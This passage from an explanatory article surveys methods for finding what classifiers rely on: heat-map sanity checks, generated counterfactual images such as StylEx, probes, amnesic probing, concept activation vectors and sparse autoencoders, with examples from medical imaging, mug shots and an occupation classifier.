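Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) gave a third reply in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They showed that a method that outputs pure noise gets an excellent score, since its maps never resemble each other. They also argued that randomising the upper layers should change a good map only partly. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make it affect the output, so a correct map leaves the lake blank both before and after. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip over layers, randomising a single layer left the class scores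 similar.

They ran their own test of the methods by covering the highlighted regions with blurred patches and measuring how the network's output changed. Guided backpropagation and LRP did much better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. But five of the six authors also wrote the SpRAy paper, which relies on LRP, and covering regions has the problems described in the previous section. Their point about noise is mathematical, so these concerns don't affect it. Their argument about lower layers doesn't resolve the problem with guided backpropagation, because Adebayo and colleagues found its maps nearly unchanged even after randomising every layer.

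Developers still use the test and read too much into it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image network. The researchers randomised the weights, found that the maps changed a great deal, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". By Binder and colleagues' argument, random speckle would also have passed. A method that fails the test on an investigator's own pictures is useless for those pictures, but passing rules out only one kind of failure.

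### Different maps for the same predictions

Sundararajan and colleagues show that LRP can produce different maps for two networks that give identical answers to every picture. LRP has this weakness because it depends on how a network calculates its answer as well as on the answer itself.

Even the way a program stores pictures can change the heat map. Suppose one program stores black as 0 and white as 1, and another stores black as −1 and white as 0. A developer adapts a network to the second program by adding 1 to every pixel in the first layer, so its predictions stay the same. A method that multiplies each gradient by the stored pixel value gives black pixels a score of zero in the first program, but gives white pixels zero in the second. Integrated gradients changes in the same way if its baseline is all zeros, because that baseline is a white image in the second program.

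People can also produce such changes on purpose. Adebayo and colleagues cite two teams, one led by Amirata Ghorbani and the other by Pieter-Jan Kindermans, that devised attacks to manipulate maps. An auditor who receives only the maps from a developer therefore has little protection against misleading ones.

### Before trusting a map

A few checks catch most of the problems above, and only one of them involves training another network.

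1. Choose the method, the baseline and the display before looking at any maps, and show positive and negative scores in different colours. With several methods to choose from, it is easy to keep the one that gives the expected picture.
2. For integrated gradients, add up the scores. If the total is far from the difference in output between the picture and the baseline, the calculation used too few steps.
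3. Repeat the map with a second baseline, for instance white or the average colour. A region that lights up with only one of them may owe its score to the baseline.
4. Redraw the maps with random weights and with a network trained on shuffled labels. If they look the same, discard the method for these pictures.
5. Look at a random sample of maps, including pictures the network got wrong, or group them all with SpRAy.
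6. List every property of the highlighted place that could be the cue, then change them one at a time and test the original network.

Even a map that passes these checks is weak evidence when it shows what everybody expected. Suppose an investigator sees a 50% chance that the retinal network relies on the optic disc. The maps will highlight the disc 90% of the time if the network relies on it, but may still do so 60% of the time if it doesn't, because the disc is bright and has a sharp edge. A highlighted disc then raises the probability only from 50% to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) = 60%. The investigator can roughly estimate how often maps highlight the disc when a network doesn't rely on it by drawing maps for networks trained on the same photographs to predict something unrelated to the disc.

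The horse tag, by contrast, was convincing because anyone could see that a tag is not part of a horse, and a map of a classifier that recognised horses would be unlikely to highlight the corner of the picture. Nobody knows in the same way which parts of a retina indicate sex or which parts of an X-ray indicate race, so a wrong map of such a network will look no stranger than a correct one. Yona and Greenfeld knew which maps were right only because they had designed the tasks, and researchers who plant cues in networks have the same advantage.

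## Generating altered images so that people can name the difference

A heat map may direct an investigator to the optic disc without showing which property of the disc matters. Investigators can also change a picture until the classifier's score moves, then ask people to compare the versions and say what changed. The altered picture is a counterfactual input, which differs from the original as little as possible while changing the output or one chosen cue. This comparison can reveal cues with no particular location, such as colour, size or exposure.

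Investigators alter the images with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic pictures of one kind, such as faces or retinas. If they changed pixels freely, tiny changes that mean nothing to a person could change the classifier's output.

### How StylEx ties the generator to the classifier

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduced StylEx, which builds on an image generator called StyleGAN2. While the generator trains, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish its images from real photographs. StyleGAN2 generates each image from several thousand numbers called style coordinates. Many of these each control one visible property, such as the size of a cat's pupils.

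An ordinary generator may leave out the details a particular classifier uses, because its training never involves that classifier. StylEx brings the classifier in, with its weights unchanged:

1. A third network, the encoder, condenses a real photograph *x* into a short list of numbers.
2. The software appends the classifier's output for the photograph, C(x), and converts the whole list into style coordinates.
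3. The generator redraws the photograph from those coordinates, producing *x′*.
4. Training penalises the generator and encoder if *x′* looks unrealistic, differs from *x*, or gets a different output from the classifier.

The penalty for a different output is

L = Σ_y C_y(x′) log( C_y(x′) / C_y(x) ),

where C_y is the probability the classifier gives to class *y*. If the classifier is 90% sure that a leaf is sick and equally sure about the redrawn leaf, the penalty is zero. If its confidence falls to 50%, the penalty is about 0.51, so the generator has to learn to draw whatever signs of disease the classifier uses.

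A search procedure called AttFind then looks for the coordinates that most affect the classifier's score for a class *y*. It takes pictures that the classifier does not assign to *y*, shifts each coordinate up and down, redraws the picture, and records the change in the score. It discards coordinates that raise the average score whether they are shifted up or down, and selects the remaining coordinate with the largest average effect. It then sets aside the pictures whose score that coordinate changed enough and repeats the search on the rest, so it can find coordinates that affect those pictures too.

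To measure the combined effect, the researchers changed up to ten attributes in each of 1,000 pictures and counted how often the classifier's answer flipped.

| Classifier | Flipped, generator trained without the classifier | Flipped, StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
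| Healthy and sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

Training the generator with the classifier made little difference for faces but was essential for retinas, where a generator trained without it produced only healthy eyes. For cats and dogs, changing the classifier's decision on 94% of the pictures took 40 attributes, so a list of the top ten leaves out much of what that classifier uses.

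People shown two animations of one attribute picked out another animation of it 92% to 98% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Other participants described the changes in a few words, and all of them used the word "glasses" for the age classifier's top attribute. The researchers ran this naming test only on faces, cats and dogs, because few lay people have words for subtle changes in a retina.

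### Steering a diffusion model

Newer methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. These methods add noise to a photograph, then remove it while steering the picture towards one that the classifier would label differently. The classifier only guides this process and plays no part in training the diffusion model.

Bender and colleagues describe several versions. ACE filters the classifier's gradient through the denoising process, which is meant to block meaningless changes that fool the classifier. It also penalises distance from the original and restores pixels that did not need to change. DiME and FastDiME instead convert the photograph into a noisy state once and keep adjusting that state. Bender's group built its own method, SCE, on ACE. SCE aims to change few things at a time and to produce several different counterfactuals of each picture. With all of these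 methods, investigators measure the effect by running the classifier on the finished picture.

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) uses only StyleGAN, because diffusion models require more computation and do not provide a ready-made list of coordinates that each control one property.

### Mug shots and judges' decisions

The most careful naming procedure comes from an economics paper, *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024). Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network to predict from a mug shot whether a judge would jail a defendant until trial. Judges are legally supposed to base that decision on the risk the defendant poses. The face alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in detention. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the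 quarter of defendants with the highest predictions and the quarter with the lowest. The difference between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was 4.8 points.

Age, sex, race, skin colour and traits studied by psychologists, such as apparent trustworthiness, explained only 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions.

*Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) explains that comparing real faces with high and low scores would have been confusing, because two people also differ in age, hair and lighting. Ludwig and Mullainathan instead morphed a single mug shot in the directions that most raised and lowered the predicted chance of detention. They did not interpret the resulting pairs themselves because they feared what they call the "Rorschach test problem", in which researchers project their own ideas onto ambiguous pictures,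 as people do with ink blots.

Online workers guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted risk, with feedback and a financial incentive to be accurate. Their accuracy rose from modestly above 50% to nearly 70%, so they were learning something about the network's score. They then described the difference in their own words. Many said that one face looked tidy and the other unkempt, a difference the researchers called "well-groomed". A separate group rated mug shots for grooming, and the ratings correlated with the network's predictions.

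The researchers then repeated the procedure with grooming held constant. The usual way to do this is to remove the part of the morphing direction that lies along the first feature. If *g* is the direction that raises the score and *u* is the direction for grooming, the new direction is

g′ = g − ( (g · u) / (u · u) ) u.

For example, if g = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), then g′ is (0, 4), so the morph no longer moves along *u*. The workers consistently named a wider, fuller face as the second feature, which the researchers called "heavy-faced".

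Judges more often released people who were well-groomed or heavy-faced. Detention rates were 5.5 percentage points lower in the top quarter for grooming than in the bottom quarter, and 7 points lower for heaviness. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either pattern.

Ludwig and Mullainathan conclude that the algorithm is "seeing" what the participants think they see. The ratings alone support only the weaker claim that grooming correlates with the network's score. Well-groomed people might also hold their heads differently or have a different expression, and the network could be relying on those cues instead. Showing that the network relies on grooming would require a fixed-model test that changes only grooming.

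Ludwig and Mullainathan did run such an experiment. Participants acting as judges read a criminal record beside a mug shot that the researchers had randomly morphed to look more or less well-groomed or heavy-faced. Participants were more likely to detain the less groomed and less heavy-faced versions. Random assignment rules out the criminal record as an explanation, but the participants were not real judges, and morphing may change other features of the face too. The researchers treat the effect on real judges as an open question.

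### Medical images read by experts

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) applied StylEx to eight medical classifiers, using photographs of the front of the eye, photographs of the retina, and chest X-rays. The table gives one attribute for each task.

| Task | AUC | Change that raised the score | The experts' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
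| Cataract | 0.873 | Spokes growing inward from the edge of the lens | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | 0.791 | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Probably a stand-in for sex |
| Poorly controlled blood sugar | 0.702 | Paler eyelid margin | Perhaps a gland disease linked to diabetes |
| Smoking | 0.708 | Wider retinal veins | Known association |
| High blood pressure | 0.778 | Narrower retinal arteries | Known sign |
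| Male sex, from the retina | 0.939 | More visible vessels behind the retina | Contradicts earlier research |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | 0.969 | Darker image | Perhaps bedside X-rays of sicker patients |
| Black race, from chest X-rays | 0.961 | More conspicuous bones | Cause unresolved |

The generator had 5,952 style coordinates. The team discarded the first 2,048, which tended to make crude and unrealistic changes. They shifted each of the others by four standard deviations in both directions on 1,000 images, and counted the images where the predicted probability changed by more than 0.15. They set the final cut-off by hand to leave about ten attributes for each classifier, so that number doesn't measure how many cues the classifier uses.

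Panels of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then studied animations of the attributes, five examples at a time. The clinicians described each change first, the social scientists read their notes and added their own views, and then the whole panel discussed possible causes. The experts could see some changes but could not describe or explain them.

The eyeliner example shows how the method can expose a confounder. The team had trained the haemoglobin network to predict sex as well, and adding eyeliner also raised the network's score for "female". Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, so the network could gain accuracy by detecting make-up.

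The retinal result is more informative than a highlighted optic disc would be, because it identifies a property that researchers can measure and change. When the vessels of the choroid, the layer behind the retina, became more visible, the network's score for "male" rose. Earlier research suggested the opposite relation. Lang and colleagues suspect that short-sightedness or pigmentation differed between the men and women in their data. If so, the visible vessels may be a shortcut.

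For race, one attribute was the height of the collarbones, and higher collarbones lowered the score for "Black". The panel suggested that their height might reflect the X-ray view, since collarbones sit higher in front-to-back X-rays taken at the bedside. In the data set, 75.9% of White patients' X-rays had that view, compared with 68.9% of Black patients'. This difference is consistent with the panel's suggestion but small, and the view alone would separate the two groups with an AUC of only about 0.54. Conspicuous bones cannot be the whole explanation either, since Gichoya's networks still recognised Black patients accurately after the team clipped the brightest areas.

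DeGrave and his two colleagues from the COVID-19 X-ray study also worked on *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), which combined generated images with physicians' judgement to examine classifiers of skin lesions. Lang and colleagues group this work with methods that transform an image of one class into another, and object that such methods cannot separate fine-grained attributes. If a mole becomes darker and more ragged while the surrounding skin turns redder, a dermatologist can list all three changes but cannot tell from that one comparison which changed the classifier's score.

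### A teacher that checks each change

When the intended cue is already known, a person only has to judge whether each alteration changed it. Bender and colleagues used this check in a repair method called counterfactual knowledge distillation. Software alters each training image until the classifier changes its answer, and a "teacher", either a person or a program, then makes the check. If the classifier now answers "blond" because the generator added make-up, the teacher rejects the new answer. The altered image then joins the training data with its original label, and the classifier trains again.

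One of their five data sets came from toxicity tests that count follicles in rat ovaries. The classifier had to distinguish primordial from growing follicles, which differ in the layers of cells around the egg. Growing follicles are usually larger, and size alone gives the correct answer for 1,235 of the 1,507 images, or 82%. The generated images differed from the originals in the follicle's size before the repair, and in the cells after it.

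The researchers measured accuracy for each of the four combinations of class and shortcut, then averaged the results. A classifier that used only the shortcut would score 50%.

| Data set | Shortcut | Original | Best rival method | With the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial squares | Background brightness | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
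| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue slides | Hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | Size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The gains are large, but in most experiments the teacher was a network trained on data without the artificial shortcut. An investigator who had such a network would have little need to repair the old one. The rival methods also had help, since they used perfect labels for the four groups. A human teacher improved the classifier too, but the researchers report this only for the artificial squares.

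As a control, Bender and colleagues used a teacher that answered at random, which reduced the classifier to guessing. They infer that the feedback, not the extra images, caused the gains. But random feedback also adds wrong labels, which would harm the classifier in any case. The better control is a rival method that used a diffusion model to add varied images without feedback. It raised the score to 54.9% for the squares and 63.1% for the smiles, and left the other three unchanged.

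### Testing one feature at a time

Chen and colleagues automate the changes and the judgement in a program called Detect. It generates a face with StyleGAN, uses gradients to find the style coordinates that most affect the classifier, and changes them one at a time by a fixed amount. It keeps changes that lower the classifier's raw score by at least 40%. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, is then used to compare the two versions and check whether a feature relevant to the task changed. If the task is to detect glasses and only the eyebrows changed, Detect counts the eyebrows as a spurious feature.

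The researchers compared two classifiers that detected glasses with almost equal accuracy, ResNet50 (99.70%) and a transformer called SWAG (99.17%). The glasses were involved in 329 of the 415 influential changes they analysed for ResNet50, and in 55 of the 168 for SWAG. ResNet50's spurious features included eyebrow height and clothing, while SWAG's included lighting and face width.

A coordinate can be labelled "spurious" even if the classifier's answer stays the same. For example, a 40% drop in the raw score, from 5 to 3, lowers the classifier's confidence only from 99.3% to 95.3%. Many coordinates also seem to control more than one feature. The researchers analysed 60 coordinates for SWAG and counted 39 as relevant and 56 as spurious, so at least 35 must be in both groups. For ResNet50, the overlap is at least 10 out of 94.

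They also retrained ResNet50's last layer on a mixture of original and generated images. Its accuracy stayed at 99.7% on ordinary photographs and rose from 93.5% to 100% on held-out generated images. The same generator and vision-language model had produced both sets of generated images, so the result doesn't show that the retraining would help with real photographs.

### When altered images mislead

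A generator may change several things at once because they occur together in its training data. If most faces with heavy eyeliner belong to women, adding eyeliner may also make the face look more feminine. Chen and colleagues found that adding glasses could slightly alter nearby shading or the eyebrows. They ignore such side effects when the relevant feature clearly changed, which could hide a classifier's reliance on eyebrows. A safer approach is to display the difference between the two images, list everything that changed, and make each change separately in a real photograph. For the haemoglobin classifier, this would mean painting eyeliner onto photographs without changing the rest of the face.

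A generator may also be unable to draw the true cue, and people will then name a less important one. Bender and colleagues showed this by replacing their generator, SCE, with ACE. ACE worked almost as well for the copyright tag, reaching 79.4%, but brought no improvement for the squares or the tissue slides. They explain that some methods are biased towards features that cover few pixels. Such a method suits the small tag but not the background of the square pictures, which fills most of the image.

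To check whether the generator loses something the classifier needs, investigators can have the generator redraw the test images without altering them, then run the classifier on the copies. If the AUC falls, something has been lost. Investigators should also report how many of the classifier's answers the named changes can flip, and repeat the search with a different kind of generator. These checks would be especially important for race in X-rays, where a network could identify race from fine grain alone.

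The opposite problem is that the generator can add features of its own. Large shifts in a coordinate can produce unrealistic images, as Lang and colleagues warn, and the classifier may respond to the distortion. Even a realistic image may contain a faint pattern that affects the score while viewers look at a more obvious but irrelevant change. Researchers should therefore compare the altered image with an unaltered copy from the same generator, because the original photograph lacks the generator's usual flaws. Random changes of the same size are another control. The guessing game in the mug-shot study also helps. If viewers cannot learn to predict which version has the higher score, the differences they see are probably not the ones that affect it.

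Viewers may also name what they expect. Lang's medical experts first assessed one attribute, a pale ring around the cornea called corneal arcus, without knowing which way it moved the score. Because arcus is more common in older people, they expected it to go with worse blood sugar, but a thicker ring lowered the score for poorly controlled blood sugar. They then proposed that the screening programme had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, leaving healthier older people in the data. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease by age supported this, but the episode shows how easily experts can explain either result.

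The selection of attributes made this problem worse. One expert in each field chose which attributes the panel would discuss, partly by whether the change looked physiologically plausible. That filter could remove the unfamiliar cues that such a study is meant to find.

Ludwig and Mullainathan's use of independent participants is a good safeguard, but participants can agree because they share expectations. Investigators can mix in control pairs that differ visibly but get the same score from the classifier. If 40% of viewers name grooming for the pairs with different scores and 35% name it for the controls, the answer reflects what people notice in faces more than what the network uses. New raters should then rate unaltered images for the named feature without knowing the classifier's output.

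## Looking for the cue inside the network

Altered images can expose a cue only if the generator can draw it and people can see it. Investigators can instead study the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes from an input and passes to the next. If a network relies on a cue, its activations must differ when the cue changes. But activations also contain a lot of information that never affects the output.

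### Reading information out with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations of one layer. To fit a linear probe, an investigator runs labelled examples through the network, records the activations *h* for each one, and finds weights *w* and a constant *b* for which

p = σ( w · h + b )

is close to 1 when the property is present and close to 0 when it is absent. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The network's own weights stay the same. Sutariya and Petersen's test for race in a disease network used a probe of this kind.

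If the probe is accurate on new examples, the layer contains information about the property. If it fails, the information may be missing or the probe may be too simple to extract it, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns that a larger probe may learn the task itself, so that its accuracy reflects the probe's abilities more than the network's. Fitting the same probe to an untrained network gives a useful baseline.

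Even a perfect probe doesn't show reliance. Suppose the last layer computes a class score s = c · h, and a cue lies along a direction *v* of length 1 in the activations. Increasing the cue by an amount *t* changes the score by

Δs = t (c · v).

The probe finds a direction from which it can read the cue. The network's reliance on the cue depends on c · v, which isn't used to fit the probe. If c · v is zero, the cue has no effect on the score, but the probe may still read it without error. In the museum's beetle network, for example, a probe could probably read antenna length from the early layers, which respond to edges of all kinds, even though the network sorts the beetles by colour.

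*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared language models trained on a task that required a property, such as the tense of a verb, with models trained on a task that did not. Probes detected the property about equally well in both.

### Removing the information

If a model uses a property, removing that property from the activations should make the model worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT's ability to predict words:

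1. Fit a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every activation vector, using h′ = h − (h · v)v.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains, and repeat until probes do no better than always giving the most common answer.
4. Run the rest of the model on the altered activations and measure the change in its output.
5. Repeat the test after removing the same number of random directions.

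A probe correctly identified whether a word began a phrase 85.1% of the time, compared with 59.3% for always choosing the more common answer. But removing this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing broad word classes, such as noun and verb, lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%.

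BERT's final step therefore used word classes but apparently not phrase boundaries, although probes could detect both. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the boundaries. The result also depended on the task. When the researchers hid the words, as BERT's training does, removing information about phrase beginnings lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than removing random directions did.

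### How removal damages other information

Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activation vectors to erase each word's grammatical role. Word accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it, to 12.3%. Removing that many directions must leave very little information of any kind, so the drop provides almost no evidence about whether BERT uses grammatical roles.

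Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two methods that change the activations less. Mean projection finds a direction for each class by subtracting the average activations of all the other classes from the average for that class. It therefore needs only 41 directions for the 41 grammatical roles, whereas the older method took 779 projections when they repeated it. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could read.

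The table shows BERT's word accuracy after each removal, with the result for random directions in brackets. The original accuracy was 94.1%.

| Method | Grammatical role | Fine word class | Broad word class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

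With repeated probes, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three cases. The apparent importance of grammatical role also varied, from a loss of 85 percentage points to a loss of 7. After each of the three methods, a probe for grammatical role did about as well as always giving the most common answer, so most of the 85-point loss must have come from removing other information.

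As a further control, the researchers gave the model the correct grammatical roles after removing them and trained its output layer to use them. Accuracy recovered to 87.1% with repeated probes and to about 97% with the other two methods. If restoring the roles repairs the damage, the removal probably took little else that mattered. But this control isn't conclusive, because the model may learn to use the restored roles to make up for other losses.

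Removal can also mislead when the probe's direction mixes the cue with something correlated with it. In the museum's photographs, beetles with green wing cases usually have long antennae, so a probe for antenna length can improve its predictions by using colour too. Suppose antenna length lies along (1, 0), colour lies along (0, 1), and the probe's direction is (0.8, 0.6). The network's score is the colour coordinate alone. For a photograph with activations (0, 1), removing the probe's direction gives (−0.48, 0.64), so the score falls from 1 to 0.64 and the curator would wrongly conclude that the network relies on antenna length.

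Training the probe on photographs in which colour and antenna length vary independently would reduce this problem but might not eliminate it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that probes gave some weight to other features even in a set-up designed to favour the right ones. All of these methods can also miss a cue that the network uses, because they remove only what a linear probe can read. Later layers may still extract the cue in a more complicated form, so an unchanged output doesn't prove that the network ignores it.

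### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to test a named concept without removing anything. To test whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, an investigator collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, and runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer. The investigator then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector *v* is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped pictures' activations.

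The next step measures whether moving a zebra picture's activations slightly in that direction would raise the score for "zebra". For a picture *x*, the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇F( h(x) ) · v,

where *F* computes the class score from the layer's activations *h*(x), and ∇F is its gradient. If the gradient is (2, −1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a little more "stripedness" would raise the score. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the fraction of pictures in the class with a positive sensitivity.

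A high TCAV score doesn't mean a large effect, because a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10. In the last hidden layer, where the class score is usually a simple weighted sum of the activations, the gradient is the same for every picture. Any direction with an effect, even a random one, therefore gets a TCAV score of either 0 or 1.

To screen out meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues refit the vector, typically 500 times, with a different set of random pictures each time. They accept the concept only if the average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5 in a t test. The test rejected some vectors for "dotted" that had scored highly for zebras. But the concept pictures stay the same in every run, so if all the striped things stood on grass, all 500 vectors would partly represent grass and the test would not detect the problem. Sorting unrelated pictures by their similarity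 to the vector may reveal it. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes using a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first, which suggests that the vector partly represented business clothes.

The researchers also tested TCAV on networks trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. The captions matched the pictures more often in some training sets than in others. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed roughly how much each network relied on the picture itself, and TCAV scores closely tracked that accuracy. Fifty people who saw heat maps from the same networks identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

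In a network that graded diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, the score for mild disease was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with moderate disease, the next grade up. This may explain why the network often graded mild cases as moderate, but nobody tested that by altering the aneurysms and checking the grades. A doctor who reviewed the result said she would want the model to give that sign less weight for mild disease.

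*Explaining Explainability* (2024) lists three further problems with concept vectors. They can be inconsistent between layers, mixed up with other concepts, and dependent on where the concept appears in the picture. Kim's method treats each position in a layer's grid as a separate set of numbers, so a vector learned from photographers' tags in the lower left corner might not detect a tag in the upper right.

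### Separating a heat map by hidden unit

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which exposed the photographer's tag, adds up the contributions of all the hidden units in one map. A highlight on a bird's head may therefore combine contributions from units that respond to the beak, the eye and the feathers.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes a way to separate these contributions. The investigator chooses a set of hidden units, θ, and calculates a map R(x|θ) from only the relevance that passes through them. If a unit that responds to beaks receives 6 of a score's 10 points, and one that responds to feathers receives the other 4, the map for the beak unit distributes only the 6.

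For the fingerprint matcher, separate maps might show whether the highlighted deltas affected the output mostly through units that respond to ridge direction or units that respond to minutiae. But someone would still have to work out what each unit responds to, and many units respond to several unrelated things.

### Sparse autoencoders

One explanation for these mixed units is that networks represent more features than they have units, so each feature is spread over many units and each unit takes part in many features. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It is a second, small network that rewrites an activation vector *x* as a much longer list of numbers *f*, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the original from that list:

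f = max( 0, W₁x + b₁ ),  x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises using many features. Nobody supplies labels for the features, so an investigator names a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

The penalty can favor one combined feature over two separate ones. The vector (1, 1) can be the sum of two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single diagonal feature of length 1 reproduces it with strength of about 1.41, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. This is helpful if the diagonal represents one real property. But if green wing cases and long antennae nearly always occur together, the autoencoder may learn one feature for the combination, and the curator still can't tell which of the two the classifier relies on.

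Recent work applies the method to images. The autoencoder in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) expands the 768 activations for each patch of a picture into 8,192 features, so an investigator can see where in the picture each feature is active. *The Deepfake Detective* (2025) trains a separate autoencoder on each of several layers of a network that detects faked images, and records how often each feature is active. Those frequencies could help find shortcuts, because a feature for something like the photographer's tag should be active in a minority of the horse pictures and almost no others.

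With thousands of features, some will match the label by chance. If none of 8,192 features were really related to it, about 410 would still pass a test at the 5% level. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) addresses this with "knockoffs", artificial copies of the features that imitate the correlations among them but carry no extra information about the label. A feature counts as a discovery only if it matches the label clearly better than its copy does.

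### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) give the best demonstration that sparse features can identify what a classifier relies on, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier on the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. On a balanced test set that included female professors and male nurses, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the profession only 61.9% of the time.

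The researchers estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's error. Measuring this separately for every feature would have been slow, so they approximated it with integrated gradients, the method described earlier for heat maps. They found 67 influential features, inspected the texts that activated each one, judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, and set those to zero.

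| Version of the classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

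The classifier's weights stayed the same in the second row, so the large fall in agreement with gender is good evidence that the original classifier relied on gender. Accuracy for professions rose, which also suggests that the removal did little damage to useful information. Marks and colleagues found almost no single neurons interpretable. Removing the neurons most responsible for predicting gender worked far less well than the main method, and it required labels that the main method didn't need.

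Marks and colleagues claim that the method works without knowing the unwanted cue in advance. The procedure doesn't require that knowledge, but they had it, because they had built the data set to confound gender with profession. Features that respond to feminine language are easy to reject when you expect them. The test would be stronger if the judges didn't know how the data had been chosen. The autoencoders also failed to capture 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, so a cue could remain in the part that nobody can inspect.

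### Finding candidate cues in text

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method that uses sparse features to search a collection of texts for anything that predicts a label. The method trains an autoencoder on text embeddings, each a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises one text, and selects the features that best predict the label. A language model then reads texts with high and low values of each selected feature and describes how they differ.

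The description may not match the feature exactly. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much predictive power is lost. If *S* is the difference in the average label between texts with and without a property, for labels between 0 and 1, then

S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ,

where δ measures the mismatch. Suppose the feature is active in 90% of the texts that fit the description, 90% of the texts that activate it fit the description, and both are rare. Then δ is a little over 0.1, so a feature with a difference of 0.30 has a description with a difference of at least about 0.19. If the two overlapped only 70% of the time, δ would exceed 0.3 and the guarantee would be worthless. Testing the descriptions on new texts is therefore essential.

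Movva and colleagues did so with 20 descriptions for each of three data sets: news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Of the 60 descriptions, 45 were significant predictors on new texts when considered together, compared with at most 24 for three other methods. For example, headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and those with a question for the reader got fewer. For the speeches, the whole procedure took 18 minutes and cost $1.29. Two other methods that relied more on language models took 10 to 15 hours and cost $11 and $70.

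These cues predict a label, and the method does not examine a classifier. An investigator could adapt it by replacing the label with a classifier's output, which would find properties that correlate with the classifier's decisions. Each property would still need a fixed-model test.

### When simple methods do as well

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on sparse features with ordinary probes trained on raw activations, using 113 data sets and including difficult conditions such as few examples or many wrong labels. The sparse-feature probes beat the ordinary ones only 2.2% of the time. That rose to 19.6% when the sparse-feature probes could use the whole text and the ordinary ones only its last token (a word or piece of a word), but fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could use the whole text too.

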